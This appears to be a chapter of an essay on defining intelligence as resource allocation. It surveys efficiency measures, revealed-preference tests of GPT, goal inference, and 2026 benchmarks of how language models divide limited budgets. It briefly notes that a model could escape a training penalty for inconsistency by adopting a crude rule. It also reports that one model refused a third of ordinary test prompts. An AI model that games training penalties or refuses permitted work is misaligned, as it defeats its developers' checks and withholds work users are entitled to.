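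Suppose three AI systems translate the same batch of documents equally well, with some help from human experts.

| System | Machine-hours | Expert-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

A beats C outright because it uses less of both resources. B doesn't, because it needs one more machine-hour. But a manager could have A translate two-thirds of the documents and B the rest. If the hours grow in proportion to the work, this takes 3⅓ machine-hours and 4⅔ expert-hours, two-thirds of what C uses of each, so C scores 67%. Charts of AI models' cost and performance often show the same kind of frontier.

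A and B both score 100%, and only prices can rank them.

| Price of a machine-hour | Price of an expert-hour | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $50 | $320 | $160 | $400 |
| $10 | $10 | $80 | $80 | $120 |
| $60 | $10 | $180 | $380 | $370 |

In the last row, B costs more than C, even though B is on the frontier and C wastes a third of everything it uses. The textbook chapter *Efficiency Measures* compares such cases to running at full speed in the wrong direction.

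Farrell split overall efficiency into two factors. Technical efficiency compares a system with the frontier, and price efficiency measures how well its mix of resources suits their prices. If machine-hours cost $10 and expert-hours cost $50, the cheapest way to do the work costs $160. C does it for $400, so its overall efficiency is 160/400, or 40%, which is its technical efficiency of 67% multiplied by its price efficiency of 60%. A has a technical efficiency of 100% and a price efficiency of 50%.

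This division is awkward for the allocation account. Technical efficiency can be measured without prices, but it is close to what Robbins called technique. Opportunity cost enters through prices, because the price of an expert-hour reflects what the expert could have done elsewhere. Technical efficiency therefore mostly leaves out the weighing of competing uses, which is how the account defines intelligence. If C wastes resources by dividing them badly among the documents, its score will reflect that waste but can't distinguish it from waste caused by poor translation technique.

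Farrell preferred to rely on technical efficiency, according to Førsund's *Economic perspectives on DEA* (2015). He thought price efficiency was too sensitive to errors in the prices and to the addition of new firms to the sample. A firm may also have chosen its resources with other prices in mind. For example, a firm that trained many experts because it expected computing to become expensive would look inefficient at today's prices, even though its choice might prove sensible in five years.

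Some outputs have no market price at all. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, wanted to compare schools in Follow Through, an American education programme. The outputs they discussed included arithmetic scores, psychological tests of pupils' attitudes and how well pupils could tread water. The inputs included teachers' hours and parents' time. Their method, data envelopment analysis, gives each school the score

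*h* = max (Σ *u*ᵣ*y*ᵣ / Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ),

where the *y*ᵣ are the school's outputs, the *x*ᵢ are its inputs, and *u*ᵣ and *v*ᵢ are weights. The method chooses whichever weights give that school the highest score, provided that no school would score above 1 with the same weights.

For the translation systems, the method again gives C a score of 67%. The weights most favourable to C count a machine-hour and an expert-hour equally. C then uses 12 hours in total and A and B use 8 each. Counting only machine-hours would lower C's score to 40%, and counting only expert-hours would lower it to 29%.

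The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how much arithmetic matters compared with swimming, but this makes its scores very generous. If teachers' hours were the only input, a school with better swimming results per hour than any other would score 100%, even if its pupils learned hardly any arithmetic. The method also needs a list of outputs, so an observer couldn't use it without knowing whether the school was trying to teach swimming or keep its pool clean.

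The scores also depend on which systems are compared. Without A and B in the comparison, C would score 100%. If a new system could do the work with one hour of each resource, A and B would each fall to 50%, even though neither had changed.

### Consistent spending

Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, can test choices without a list of ends. The observer needs to know the prices a person faced and what they bought, but not why they bought it.

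Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for bread and milk. In the first week, bread costs $1 a loaf and milk $2 a bottle, and she buys two loaves and four bottles. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys four loaves and two bottles. Each week, she could have bought the other week's basket for $8. By swapping the two baskets, she could have bought the same food over the two weeks for $16 instead of $20. If she would always like a little more food, no fixed preference explains her choices.

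The general test is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If someone buys basket *t* when they could have afforded basket *s*, their choice reveals that they like *t* at least as much as *s*. These comparisons can form chains, such as *t* over *s* and *s* over *r*. A person violates GARP if they choose the basket at the bottom of a chain when the one at the top would have cost less.

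As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase the best the person could afford. "Well-behaved" means that the function is continuous, always increases with more goods, and is concave, which rules out increasing returns. To apply the theorem, one looks for a number *u* for each basket and a positive number *λ* for each shopping trip such that, for every pair of trips,

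*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices on trip *t* − amount spent on trip *t*).

Here *u* measures how good a basket is, and *λ* is roughly what another dollar would have been worth on that trip. For the shopper, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 on both trips. Each basket would have to be worse than the other, so no such numbers exist.

The critical cost efficiency index is a common measure of how badly someone violates GARP. When working out what the person could have afforded, one shrinks every budget by the same proportion, just enough to make the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction of each budget that remains. The shopper scores 0.8, and someone who satisfies GARP scores 1.

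The test's usefulness depends on the budgets it compares. If bread and milk cost the same every week, the shopper passes whatever she buys. If one week's basket is cheaper than another's, she bought it with a smaller budget, so the two choices don't contradict each other.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied. In the four versions of the task, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The model's average index was above 0.997 in all four versions, and higher than the human average.

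But the model became much less consistent when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point. This change would not affect a chooser with settled preferences, because it could buy exactly the same things either way. The model's consistency also fell when it had to pick from 11 options instead of naming any division it liked.

Later studies have also found that consistency depends on the model and how researchers question it. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) made a language model's spending substantially less consistent by assigning it a role such as economist or biotechnology expert. Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models widely violated the axioms behind expected utility, but those that reasoned for longer before answering complied far better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results vary with the prompt, the version of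 the model and what the choices are about. It adds that the theory assumes a single agent, which is harder to assume of a model that can play many roles. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role and testing whether it is consistent within that role.

Spending can be consistent without being competent. A one-line program that always spends half its points on meat and half on tomatoes satisfies GARP perfectly at any prices, and so does one that spends everything on tomatoes. Both would score at least as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo and every person in the experiment. Andrews proposes penalising inconsistent choices when training AI models, but a model could escape the penalty by adopting an equally crude rule. Andrews recommends the penalty only alongside other kinds of training, and acknowledges that a perfectly coherent model can have terrible beliefs and goals. Mazeika and colleagues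 (2025), for example, found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

Consistency can still be evidence of competence where crude rules don't work. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events, such as an event and its opposite, and found that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. But to measure accuracy, they had to compare the forecasts with what happened. Checking spending in the same way would require knowing what the buyer wanted, which the test was supposed to avoid.

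### Separating goals from skill

Afriat's theorem shows when someone's choices are consistent with pursuing a goal perfectly, but the same choices are also consistent with pursuing other goals badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

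Suppose Crusoe burns all five logs every time he has five.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To burn every log | Always takes the best option | Burns every log |
| Anything except burning every log | Always takes the worst option | Burns every log |
| Nothing | Burns every log whatever he wants | Burns every log |

Crusoe is a perfect allocator in the first row and the worst possible one in the second, while in the third there is no standard by which to judge him. Watching him for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still predict the same behaviour.

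Occam's razor might pick out the right explanation. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where an observer should infer a mind's preferences and power together, and believe in the mind only if this shortens the whole description of the evidence. If 30 coin flips land in an irregular order, supposing that somebody wanted exactly that order doesn't shorten the description, because stating what they wanted would take as many bits as listing the results.

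This rule is good at rejecting imaginary minds, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't separate a real mind's goals from its skill. Any full explanation of Crusoe's goals and skill must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanations in the table add very little to that description, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. For instance, an explanation can describe all his behaviour and add only that he wants to do exactly that.

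The explanation most people would believe is probably longer. Perhaps Crusoe wants both warmth and a fence, but forgets the fence when he is cold. A full version of this explanation has to specify how much he wants each and how far the cold distorts his judgement. Almost any explanation, including this one, also has a counterpart of nearly the same length in which Crusoe wants the exact opposite and is exactly as bad at getting it as he was good at getting what he wanted in the original.

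Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the strange explanations are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. One could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single symbol, but only by building the answer into the language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, citing evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

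People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A neighbour who saw Crusoe shivering beside an unfinished fence, for example, would assume that he did not want to freeze.

Researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with some random error. This assumption rules out a Crusoe who always does the opposite of what he wants, but it misleads researchers when people repeat a mistake. If Crusoe forgets the fence on thirty cold nights, they will become more and more certain that he never wanted one. Asking him might help, although people's answers about their own values change with something as trivial as the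 order of the questions.

An observer could instead look at how the agent decides. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and has to call or fold against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want Bob's money and think her hand will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Either would explain the call, but an observer who could read her reasoning as a program would find a calculation from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. This works only if the observer correctly interprets what the parts of the program represent. A brain has no labels to help with this, and even in a labelled program, a variable called "chance of winning" might contain something else.

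A researcher can avoid much of the difficulty by setting the goal, the budget and the prices for a test. In the revision problem, we are told what each hour is worth, so we can calculate how close an equal split comes to the best division. But the score measures the student's allocation only if the student has adopted the goal. A student who needs only 24 marks to pass, and who spends four of the ten hours with a friend, would do badly on the researcher's test but might still have spent the day well.

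## Experiments on how AI systems allocate limited budgets

In 2026, several research teams gave language models a goal and a limited budget and measured how much the models achieved. The results matter for defining intelligence as the allocation of scarce resources, because solving problems and dividing effort among them may be separate abilities. If a model can be good at one and bad at the other, anyone who defends that definition has to say which of the two is intelligence.

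### Six problems and one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models contests of six problems with one shared budget and told them to solve as many as possible. Anything a model uses on one problem is unavailable for the other five. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one. Wang, Ma and colleagues rated difficulty by how much three AI models wrote when solving the problems without a limit. The models in the contests see the problems in random order and without difficulty labels. There are 50 contests in each of three subjects: olympiad-style mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles.

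In one version of the test, a model has no tools, and its budget is a number of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. In the other, it can run commands on a computer, and the budget limits how many commands it may use for computation. Saving an answer and writing out reasoning between commands don't count toward the budget.

Some models use far more tokens than others, so Wang and colleagues based each model's budgets on how many it used without a limit. The small budget was 20% of that number and the large one 80%. For a maths contest without tools, the small budget was 19,161 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 472 for Claude Opus 4.8.

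The researchers also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, to find out how often it succeeded with a given amount. For every contest, a program then tried all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of the five amounts or nothing. It chose the affordable division with the most expected correct answers, which gives what we can call the hindsight score. A model's gap is the share of this score that it failed to reach when it divided the budget itself:

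gap = (hindsight score − contest score) / hindsight score.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved 2.34 problems per maths contest with the small token budget. Its hindsight score was 3.94, so its gap was 41%. The table gives the gaps of the six main models with the small (20%) and large (80%) budgets.

| Model | Maths, 20% | Maths, 80% | Code, 20% | Code, 80% | Puzzles, 20% | Puzzles, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
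| **Without tools** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41% | 22% | 56% | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4% | 15% | 52% | 34% | 32% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25% | 27% | 64% | 17% | 68% | 59% |
| Hy-3 | 29% | 21% | 47% | 24% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 10% | 47% | 17% | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 16% | 68% | 23% | 41% | 39% |
| **With tools** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 17% | 47% | 26% | 14% | 20% |
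| Qwen3.7-Max | 10% | 7% | 6% | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2% | 19% | 48% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Hy-3 | 47% | 63% | 67% | 61% | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 17% | 4% | 13% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 3% | 37% | 11% | 3% | 4% |

In 71 of the 72 comparisons, the model fell short of its hindsight score. The exception was Opus 4.8 in maths with tools, which matched its score when its budget was a single command and it had almost nothing to allocate. Some of the largest gaps also come from extreme budgets. GPT-5.5's gap was 82% in contests where it could write only 36 tokens for all six puzzles.

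Models that are equally good at single problems can perform very differently in a contest. On the puzzles with tools and the small budget, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 each had two commands. Their hindsight scores were 4.96 and 4.92, but Qwen solved 4.62 puzzles per contest and GPT-5.5 solved 1.80. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, whose makers do not reveal that reasoning, while Qwen could reason at length without using up its budget. With six commands, GPT-5.5 solved 4.72 puzzles out of a possible 5.24.

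### How much of the gap is poor allocation

Distraction from the contest's longer, six-problem prompt explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one. On average, the models did only 1.1 percentage points worse than when they saw the problem alone.

The hindsight score is probably too high. Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time, whatever its budget. With only five runs at each of five budget levels, the best success rate among the levels will average about 75% by chance. A program that can choose any level would pick that one and overestimate the model's success rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that five runs leave some sampling error, and they treat the score as a diagnostic rather than a result a model is guaranteed to reach.

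*R³-Bench* also compared the models' own allocations with an equal split, which gives each problem a sixth of the budget. In the ten-hour revision example, an equal split lost only 1 per cent of the marks. In the benchmark, with the large token budget, it beat the models' own allocations for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, but for four according to its results section, which names DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

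The comparison unfairly favored the equal split, which earned a full point for a problem if any of the model's 25 separate runs had reached a correct answer within a sixth of the budget. If each run had a 10% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time, but a model that actually split its budget equally would solve the problem only about 10% of the time. Despite this advantage, the equal split was sometimes useless under the small budget. GPT-5.5, for example, would have had only six tokens for each puzzle.

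The models' behavior during the contests is better evidence of poor allocation. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, with both budgets. With the small budget, models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with 17% under an equal split. Because the order was random, the first problem was no more likely than the others to deserve a larger share. A model that cannot tell which problems are easy has no better order to follow than the given one, but it should still leave a problem when it is making little progress.

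Ten people read the contest records and classified the failures on problems that the hindsight division would have given budget to. When the models had tools and the small budget, the most common cause of failure for four of them was having used the budget on other problems. This accounted for 95% of such failures by Hy-3 and 66% by GPT-5.5. With the large budget, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress on a problem they could solve. Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never substantially changed their strategy in response to what they observed, while the other four models made substantial changes in 39% to 63% of contests.

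Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gap merely reflects general ability. They compared the gap with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than fifty benchmarks, and found no reliable relationship. But they included only five models, so they could easily have missed a real one.

Wang and colleagues prompted three models to try every problem once before spending a second command on any of them. A second version of the prompt also limited how much they could recheck finished answers. At least one version improved the score in six of nine combinations of model and subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10 programming problems per contest under the first rule, but Hy-3's fell from 1.22 puzzles to 0.48. All three models improved at programming, perhaps because running a program shows whether it is worth more work, while a quick look at a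 puzzle may reveal little.

### When actions have different prices

*R³-Bench* charges the same for every token or command, while *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sets different prices for different ways of finding an answer. Searching local documents costs 18 units, reading one costs 22, a web search costs 70 and a deep-research tool costs 260. A system has to decide whether the cheap evidence is good enough, whether to spend more on a stronger model, and when to report that a question has no supported answer.

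In one of the 304 tasks, the question is which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. Searches that use few units cannot find the answer, Marvel, but the budget of 480 units is enough for deep research. In another task, the question is who introduced a fourteenth-century notation system. A local document contains the answer, John Kukuzelis, and the budget is only 90 units. A simple program that always uses deep research answers both questions correctly but uses 364 units on the second.

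Wu and colleagues wrote two such programs as controls and gave them the correct answer whenever they looked in the right place. Both programs seem excellent when every task counts equally, so the researchers divided the tasks into one group where spending more is often necessary and another where a system should save. They used the lower of the two success rates as the score.

| System | All tasks | Tasks that often need spending | Tasks that need saving | Score |
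|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program that always pays more | 76% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Second program that always pays more | 73% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 24% | 30% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 22% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The score reveals weaknesses in both programs, but it misses some waste. In 53 of the 222 tasks in the first group, a cheap model was sufficient, but the programs lost no points for paying for an expensive one because the budget covered it. The low scores of the three language models also partly reflect wrong answers unrelated to spending.

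Wu and colleagues varied the budget to isolate its effect. On the 115 questions that needed deep research, GPT-5.4 never used it with a budget of 202 units, which was too small. It used deep research once with 370 units and three times with 644, although both budgets were sufficient. Gemini instead used deep research when it didn't need to. On 72 questions that could be answered with evidence requiring fewer units, it used deep research for 1.4% of them with the small and medium budgets and for 19.4% with the largest. Staying within a budget is therefore poor evidence of good allocation, since a system can do that by giving up early.

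Four other systems, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8, scored between 45% and 54%. They worked in a different environment with different prices, and the researchers could not recover how much each had spent, so these scores measure how often the systems succeeded but not how economically they did so.

### Running a simulated company

A company's finance chief has to keep allocating resources for years, and early choices limit later ones. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put eleven models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for up to 132 months. The company starts with $15 million. Each month, the model can close the books to see the company's finances accurately, ask for new capital, or do nothing. Capital takes one to six months to arrive, and the simulation ends if the company runs out of cash. The simulator, EnterpriseArena, includes three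 economic crises, according to *Procedural Graphs* (2026), which reuses it.

Two experienced finance professionals kept the company alive for the whole period. They closed the books in 94% of months and raised capital in only a few, mostly early enough to build a reserve before conditions worsened. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived in 80% of its runs and earned about half the professionals' final score. A much larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, survived in 20%. Han and colleagues report an overall survival rate of 16%, but the rates they list for the eleven models average 19%. The average is 16% only if Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived in half its runs, is left out.

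GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and never survived. It failed to use a resource, but it hardly failed to weigh one use against another, because it couldn't save an idle month for later and closing the books that month wouldn't have taken the place of anything else. Qwen3.5-397B failed by running forecast after forecast without closing the books, and by not asking for money until the cash was almost gone.

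In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how models move capital between a company's business units after hearing conflicting advice from four executives. Five models each produced workable plans in at least 11 of 13 scenarios. Each model's lowest score was for boldness, which measures whether the amount of capital it moved suited the company's situation. The benchmark is called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which a model runs a startup for 500 simulated days.

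The models were mostly small, such as Gemma-4-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, and each attempted every scenario only once. The test also depends on the researchers' judgement of how much risk a company should take. They accepted several strategies in many scenarios, but a model could still lose marks for taking more or less risk than they thought right.

Other business simulations have similar problems. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), only three of twelve models reliably finished a simulated year with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, but GLM-5 cost one-eleventh as much to run. Which model allocated better depends on whether that running cost counts. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 models bid against one another for scarce stock, and one earned nothing because it never submitted a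 valid bid.

These simulations show that many models run companies badly, but they don't show why. A model can go bankrupt because it divides resources poorly, makes mistakes about how loans work, stops pursuing the task or fills in a form incorrectly. Only *R³-Bench* measures how well the same model can do each part of the work separately.

### Nine agents and two servers

Most of these experiments used models released in the first half of 2026 or earlier. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But it studied how separate agents share a resource, so its results do not show whether the newer models would do better on *R³-Bench*.

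In the main comparison, nine agents each have one job to finish and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A can complete six jobs and server B two. An official report still lists A as broken, but every agent sees a record that A has just completed a job. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

*C* = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. If all nine choose A, they complete six and leave B idle.

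Four of the models sent almost every job to A and completed about six on average. Gemini sent too many to B and averaged 4.88. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, the group would have averaged 7.40. The agents understood the evidence that A was working, and each was trying only to finish its own job. But when the other eight all choose A, an agent can raise its chance of success from two-thirds to 100% by choosing B.

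Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average to 7.38 jobs for Sol and 7.42 for Gemini. The numbers helped because they differed; in a further test, Sol completed 7.25 jobs when the agents had different numbers and only 5.12 when they all had the same one. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers, and Opus refused to answer a third of the time when given one. Haiku did spread its jobs when a rule told each agent which server to use for its number.

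In Gode and Sunder's market, the auction rules made up for the random traders' lack of intelligence. In this experiment, capable agents wasted capacity because they reasoned alike and no rules divided them between the servers.

### A price for thinking

Another way to improve a model's use of its budget is to make the allocation decision for it. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the leading machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that divides a fixed number of tokens among a batch of questions before the model starts answering them.

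The method assumes that a model needs some minimum number of tokens, *τ*, before it has any chance of answering a question. Beyond that point, extra tokens help a great deal at first, then less, and eventually do harm. The value of spending *t* tokens is

*φ*(*t*) = 0 if *t* < *τ*, and *α*(*t* − *τ*)*e*^(−*β*(*t* − *τ*)) otherwise,

where *α* is how fast the value rises at first and *β* is how quickly the benefit fades. A small separate model estimates *τ* from the wording of the question. Wan and colleagues trained it on the lengths of the main model's answers to other problems. They use the same *α* and *β* for every question in a batch.

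The shadow price, *λ*, is the value that one more token would add to the whole batch. As in Omohundro's resource balance principle, each question that receives any tokens should receive them until the marginal return falls to this common price. The resulting amount is

*t*\* = *τ* + (1/*β*) × [1 − *W*(*λe*/*α*)],

where *W*(*z*) is the number *w* for which *we*^*w* = *z*. If the answer is worth less than its tokens cost at that price, so that *φ*(*t*\*) is less than *λt*\*, the method abandons the question and gives it nothing.

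The program finds the price by trial and error. It tries a price, adds up the tokens all the questions would receive, then raises the price if the total exceeds the budget or lowers it if tokens are left over. Suppose there are 600 tokens for three questions with minimums of 100, 300 and 900, *α* is 1, and *β* is 0.01.

| Price per token | First question | Second question | Third question | Total |
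|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 197 | 397 | 997 | 1,592 |
| 0.05 | 188 | 388 | 0 | 576 |
| 0.10 | 178 | 0 | 0 | 178 |

The search settles on a price just above 0.037, which gives the first two questions 191 and 391 tokens and the third none. An equal split would give each question 200 tokens, enough only for the first, and would achieve half the total value. The example also shows that the theory is slightly wrong where Wan and colleagues state that some price always uses up the budget exactly. Abandoning a question removes all its demand at once, so the total can jump past the budget. Here the best price leaves 18 tokens unused, and any price low enough to readmit the third question would require more than 1,500 tokens.

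Wan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with two Qwen models, without retraining them. With an average of 256 tokens per question, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Method | Mixed questions | Mostly easy | Mostly hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| In proportion to predicted length | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Abandon the longer half | 11.0 | 31.6 | 4.0 |
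| Shortest first until the budget runs out | 14.2 | 32.8 | 6.0 |
| Shadow price | 14.6 | 33.0 | 6.2 |
| True lengths known in advance | 19.0 | 42.2 | 9.6 |

Almost all the improvement came from abandoning some questions. Predicting how many tokens each question needed made results worse when the method still tried to answer them all, because nearly every question then received too few. Taking the shortest questions first did almost as well as balancing marginal returns. With 2,048 tokens per question, allocating by shadow price beat an equal split by at most 1.4 percentage points.

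The small predictor can rank questions by length from their wording alone, so a much more capable model in the *R³-Bench* contests could probably have done something similar before starting on the first problem.

### The model or the scheduler

On the mixed questions, the shadow-price method raised the share of correct answers from 3.0% to 14.6% without changing the model that answered them. If intelligence is the allocation of scarce resources, the credit for this gain belongs to the predictor and the price search, which made the allocation. Yet the predictor only estimates how long an answer will be, and the search only adjusts a number. Neither could solve any of the problems, and few people would call the two together more intelligent than the model they direct.

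The scheduler is optional, so a defender of the definition who credits the combined system still has to say how intelligent the model is on its own. Crediting the combined system is sensible for a customer who only wants correct answers.

Another reply, following Wellman, is that solving a problem is itself allocation, because a model has to choose which ideas to pursue. But if solving problems and dividing a budget are the same ability, models that are equally good at single problems should usually divide a budget about equally well. Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 did not, at least with two commands each. A defender of the definition could count only the choices within a problem, but then "good allocation" would again just mean good thinking.

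People face the same situation in exams. A candidate who spends the entire exam on the first question may be an excellent mathematician with poor exam technique. If a friend could whisper when to move on, the candidate would get a higher mark without knowing any more mathematics. Most people would probably count the candidate's sense of timing as one part of intelligence and mathematical ability as a larger part. That fits the milder claim that allocation is one component of intelligence among several.

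The ability to allocate effort is not completely separate from the ability to do mathematics, because judging when to continue or stop takes some understanding of the mathematics. A scheduler that uses only the question can detect that a problem looks long, but it can't detect that a proof has just reached a dead end or is one line from finished. The solver is in the best position to judge that. Wang and colleagues suggest training models to decide for themselves when to continue, switch or stop, but they have not yet tried it.

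## What the proposal would change in evaluating AI systems

Most AI benchmarks give a system one task at a time and report the share it solves. If intelligence is good allocation, these tests leave out the main part of it, because the system never has to give up one task to work on another. A test of allocation needs several tasks that share a budget, a stated value for each task, and an estimate of what the best division of the budget would achieve, all of which *R³-Bench* has.

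These requirements follow from defining intelligence as the allocation of scarce resources. Someone who defines it as the ability to achieve goals could run the same test, but would treat the result as a measure of one skill among many. The allocation account also gives reasons to publish what resources each system used, to test it with several resource budgets, and to measure its skill separately from its values. These three practices are good under any definition, because a score is hard to interpret without them.

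### Reporting what a result cost

ARC Prize already plots each system's score against its cost per task. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the choice by describing true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This goes beyond Chollet's formula for learning efficiency, which leaves out money and energy.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) includes in its results the model's settings and the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

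| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard ($ thousands) | Cost, adapter ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |

Raising the effort setting made the whole run cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer actions. With maximum effort and the adapter, the model scored about seven times as many percentage points per dollar as with medium effort and the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A score per dollar therefore describes a model together with its settings and software.

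ARC Prize's competitions fix the hardware and the time instead of measuring the cost afterwards. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, using four graphics chips for twelve hours. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. The limits stop competitors from raising their scores by using more computing during the test. They don't cover training beforehand, which Frieder used for one entry in each competition.

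Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy in one number, the expected cost of a correct answer:

*v* = *C* / *R*,

where *C* is the cost of one attempt and *R* is the chance that it succeeds. A model that charges 2 cents and is right 10% of the time costs 20 cents per correct answer. One that charges 10 cents and is right 80% of the time costs 12.5 cents, so the model with the higher price is the better buy.

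Erol and colleagues compared models released in 2024 and early 2025 by calculating what each problem would cost if a user could choose between the model and a human expert. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the cheapest at $0.00005 per problem, while OpenAI's o1 cost $0.02. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the average cost was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B available and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

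Energy is another possible denominator. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide a model's accuracy by the average power it draws. They found that, among models small enough to run outside a data centre, the best combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold on this measure between 2023 and 2025. The share of questions it answered successfully rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, and their figures imply that its average power fell from about 293 watts to 171.

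Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, so this score does not account for how long an answer takes. A machine that draws 100 watts for an hour uses 3,600 times as much energy as one that draws 100 watts for a second, but both get the same score if they are equally accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also divide accuracy by the energy used, in joules. By that measure the improvement was 18-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner.

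Energy scores also depend on the chip. The same models achieved 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, as on Apple's M4 Max. A better chip is useful, but few people would say it makes the model more intelligent. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence much as Wang does, as adaptation with limited resources, and proposes a theoretical measure that uses the physical minimum energy for computation to compare intelligent machines.

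### Testing with several budgets

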